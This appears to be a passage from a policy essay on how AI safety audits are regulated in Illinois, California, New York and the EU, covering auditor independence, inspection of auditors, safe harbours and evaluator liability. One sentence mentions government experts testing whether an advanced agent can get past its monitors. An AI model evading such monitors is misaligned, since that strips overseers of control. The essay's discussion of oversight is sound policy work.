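California's rule on business relationships is broader than Illinois's, which forbids the auditor and developer from having "a financial interest in the other party". A consulting firm that runs a joint business with a developer, as Accenture does with Anthropic, might satisfy the Illinois rule if neither owns a stake in the other. Under California's rule, the firm would find it harder to explain why the relationship doesn't impair its judgement.

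AB 1405 also requires auditors to report the limits of their work, including anything in scope that they didn't assess and any important gaps in their access. This is useful because it makes auditors list what they took on trust. But the report goes to the client, and the law doesn't require the client to publish it.

The second law, SB 813, lets the state designate auditors with expertise in AI risk as *independent verification organisations*. California's Government Operations Agency must set the criteria for designation by 2028. Developers don't have to hire these organisations, but those that do can pay them market-rate fees, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result of the assessment. The organisations must report every year to the agency and the legislature on their methods and funding.

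New York's law contains even less on auditing. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the original proposal required an outside review of each developer's safety plan, but the final version doesn't. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that developers must still disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments. A company could comply by disclosing that none did. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and lets a new state office make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

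Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice are expected to appoint qualified, independent evaluators for their most capable models, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company made an early and genuine search and found nobody qualified. After release, they also have to give some outside evaluators free access to the model, including versions with the fewest safeguards, and they promise not to take legal action against evaluators who follow certain rules.

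| | Who chooses and pays the auditor | Continuing outside monitoring | What the public gets | Whether an audit shields the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Illinois SB 315** | The developer | No, an annual audit | A summary and a redacted report | No |
| **California SB 813 and AB 1405** | The developer, if it wants an audit | No | Information about the auditors, but no audit reports | No, but a court can consider the audit as evidence |
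| **New York RAISE Act** | No audit required | No | A statement of how far outside evaluators were involved | No |
| **EU Code of Practice** | The developer, which must also offer some evaluators free access | No, though evaluators get access after release | Summaries of the company's own reports, where needed | No, though following the Code helps show compliance with the AI Act |

When a developer has an auditor, the developer chooses it. That arrangement led pollution auditors in Gujarat to misreport. Researchers there tested remedies such as assigning auditors at random and paying them from a central fund, but none of these laws uses those remedies. The laws also don't require outsiders to watch the monitors continuously. In Illinois, a developer must by default send the state a summary of its internal risk assessments every three months, but it writes the summary itself.

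The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would require large developers to undergo an annual independent audit of compliance, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House referred the bill to committee on 23 July 2026, and it was still pending there in September. If Congress passes an audit requirement at least as strict as Illinois's, the state could let developers comply with the federal rules instead.

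### Accreditation and the auditor of auditors

Neither state requires audits by licensed auditors, because Illinois doesn't license them and California doesn't require anyone to hire one. California's agency would mostly respond to complaints. It can investigate reported violations, remove auditors from the register and refer cases to the attorney general, but the law doesn't require it to inspect audits routinely.

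A client is unlikely to complain about a lenient audit, and outsiders rarely see enough to do so. The auditor's own staff are in the best position to report bad work, and AB 1405 protects them from retaliation if they do. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports an official estimate that an earlier version of the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run.

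Under the two California laws, if the agency withdraws an organisation's SB 813 designation, the organisation can still sell covered audits unless the agency also removes it from the register.

Accreditation has the same weakness as registration, since it mainly tests whether an auditor can do good work. TÜV Rheinland had official approval the whole time it was certifying PIP. Someone has to reopen individual audits to find out whether the work was good.

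In the US, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects financial audit firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and other firms at least once every three years. Inspectors choose some audits, often the riskier ones, and read the auditor's working papers to see whether the evidence supported the opinion. They found that it didn't in about 40% of the audits they reviewed in 2022, 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024.

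An auditor can reach the right answer with too little evidence, and inspectors deliberately look where they expect problems, so these figures don't mean that 40% of companies published false accounts. But the figures are high for a mature profession with detailed standards, and it would be surprising if AI auditors did better in their first years.

The best evidence that inspections help comes from foreign audit firms. Some countries refused to let the PCAOB inspect firms on their territory, so Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) could compare auditors who faced inspection with similar ones who didn't. The auditors who faced inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report serious weaknesses in its controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. The countries may have differed in other ways, but we would expect this pattern if the threat of inspection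 made auditors more careful.

Inspectors can be compromised too. KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, hired people from the PCAOB and used them to get confidential lists of the audits inspectors planned to examine. Its staff then reviewed the paperwork for those audits. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. An AI inspectorate would recruit from the same small group of experts as the auditors it inspects, so it would need strict rules on job moves and would have to guard its inspection plans as carefully as a company guards its seeded tests.

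Two federal proposals include some supervision of auditors. The draft Great American AI Act would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation license and oversee verification organisations, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, report every year on whether AI auditors remain independent of the industry, according to the forum post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. A yearly report could show Congress that auditors in general were becoming too friendly to developers, but it would be a poor way to catch a single bad audit.

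Strict approval can also create a shortage of auditors. After the PIP scandal, the EU made certifiers of medical devices reapply under tougher rules. Too few qualified in time to handle the work, and in 2023 the EU gave manufacturers until 2027 or 2028 to get new certificates for many existing devices. Few organisations can assess advanced AI models, so a slow licensing process could easily leave developers unable to hire the auditors they are required to use.

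Governments could do some of the auditing themselves. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Merlin Stein and colleagues, 2024) compares auditing in nine regulated settings to work out which parts of AI auditing belong with the state. It concludes that public bodies should be directly involved in safety-critical evaluations, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings, because this work is dangerous to get wrong, involves very sensitive information and is expensive to verify. Private auditors under public supervision could handle governance and security audits, which other industries already understand well, and tests that need only ordinary access to a model.

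Dividing the work between private firms and government makes sense for monitoring. A private firm could check whether alerts reach the right people, while government experts test whether an advanced agent can get past the monitors. A government body also doesn't depend on the developer for future business. But it may be under political pressure to go easy on a national champion, and the FAA shows that an agency can lose the expertise it needs to supervise an industry.

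Stein and colleagues estimate that a jurisdiction as large as the US or the EU might need hundreds of staff, comparable to regulators of nuclear power or medicines. The EU appointed 60 independent experts in June 2026, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), which is a start but far short of a full-time inspectorate. Nine industries are a small sample, and comparing them can suggest which arrangements suit AI but can't prove they would work.

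### Safe harbours

A *safe harbour* is a rule that protects a company from some legal claims if it does something specified, such as passing an audit. The drafts of SB 813 reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show California changing its mind about this:

| Version | Effect if someone was injured by a certified model |
|---|---|
| Early draft | Certification was a defence to liability |
| Later draft | The court would presume that the developer had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person proved otherwise |
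| Final law | An audit that met a recognised standard is relevant evidence, but doesn't decide the case |

The argument for a safe harbour is that developers need a reason to volunteer for audits. Audits are expensive and may uncover embarrassing problems, and the final law offers audited developers only a slightly better position in court. Some developers will want an audit anyway, to satisfy insurers, large customers or commitments like the White House accord, but those with the most to hide probably won't.

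Making certification a complete defence seems much too generous to developers. It would stop an injured person from recovering from the developer, and they might not be able to recover from the auditor either, because under *Ultramares* and *Caparo* auditors owe most outsiders no duty of care. In that case nobody would be liable, even if the audit was careless and the developer knew about the fault.

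The presumption of care is more reasonable, but only if careful developers are much more likely than careless ones to pass an audit. Suppose half of developers are careful, and 95% of careful developers and 60% of careless ones pass. A developer that passes then has a 61% chance of being careful, which is too low for a court to presume much from it. If only 10% of careless developers passed, the chance would be 90% and the presumption would be easier to defend. Nobody has measured these rates for AI audits, so California was probably right to let the judge or jury decide how much weight to give an audit.

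Safe harbours for evaluators are a different and better idea, because they protect them from the company they are criticising without taking away any rights from the people a model injures. The EU Code's promise against legal retaliation covers evaluators who avoid things like deliberately disrupting the model or misusing private data, and who follow the company's policy for disclosing flaws.

### Heavy liability and small evaluators

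Many AI evaluators are small non-profits or young companies. If courts made them pay for every disaster they failed to predict, they might stop doing audits, leaving only large consulting firms with other business to protect.

Consider an evaluator that charges $500,000 for an audit. Even if it works carefully, there is a 1% chance that it will miss a fault that later causes $500 million of damage. If it works carelessly, the chance is 3%. Careful work costs it an extra $80,000. A court would hold it responsible for a tenth of the damage, or $50 million, whether or not it had been careful. The table shows how its incentives depend on the most it could lose:

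| Most the evaluator can lose | Expected cost per careful audit | Expected saving from being careful |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $500,000 | $1 million |
| $5 million | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| $3 million | $30,000 | $60,000 |

With $50 million at stake, the expected cost uses up the whole fee, so even a careful evaluator should leave the business. Limiting the amount at stake to $5 million makes the work affordable, and being careful still saves more than the $80,000 it costs. With a $3 million limit, being careless is cheaper. The break-even limit is $80,000 / 0.02 = $4 million.

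An evaluator with only $3 million and no insurance can't pay more than $3 million in damages, whatever the law says. Heavy liability could therefore drive out careful evaluators that fear financial ruin, while doing little to discipline careless ones with few assets to lose.

Requiring courts to find carelessness before imposing damages would help, since a careful evaluator would then rarely have to pay them. But it wouldn't remove the problem. AI audits have no settled standards, so an evaluator can't be sure what a court will consider careful, and it would have to pay lawyers even if it won.

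Evidence from accounting gives some reason to worry less about small firms leaving. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox (2011) found that more than 600 small audit firms left the American market after Congress tightened regulation in 2002. Those that left had done worse work on average than those that stayed, and their clients tended to get better audits from the firms that replaced them. But many audit firms remained in that market. If two of the six organisations able to test an advanced model stopped doing so, developers might have nobody suitable to hire, even if those two were the weakest.

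A limit on damages combined with compulsory insurance would deal with most of this. Germany has long limited the liability of financial auditors. After the payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020 with €1.9 billion missing, Germany raised the limit for audits of listed companies to €16 million and removed it for gross negligence. A similar rule for AI would protect an evaluator that made an honest mistake in a difficult test, but not one that signed off on a detection rate without running the test.

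Insurance weakens evaluators' incentive to be careful if the insurer pays for everything. Insurers can counter this by charging careless evaluators more, refusing to cover some of them, or making them pay the first part of each claim. They would need several years of claims data to do this well, and so far they have almost none for AI audits.

A limit on an evaluator's liability also leaves someone else with a large loss. In the example, an evaluator that pays its maximum of $5 million covers 1% of the damage. The victims bear most of the rest if the developer also has a safe harbour. Otherwise, they can claim it from the developer, which controls the model, earns the money from it and can pay far more. Legislators can therefore be fairly lenient with honest evaluators, but only if they don't give the same protection to the developers who hire them.
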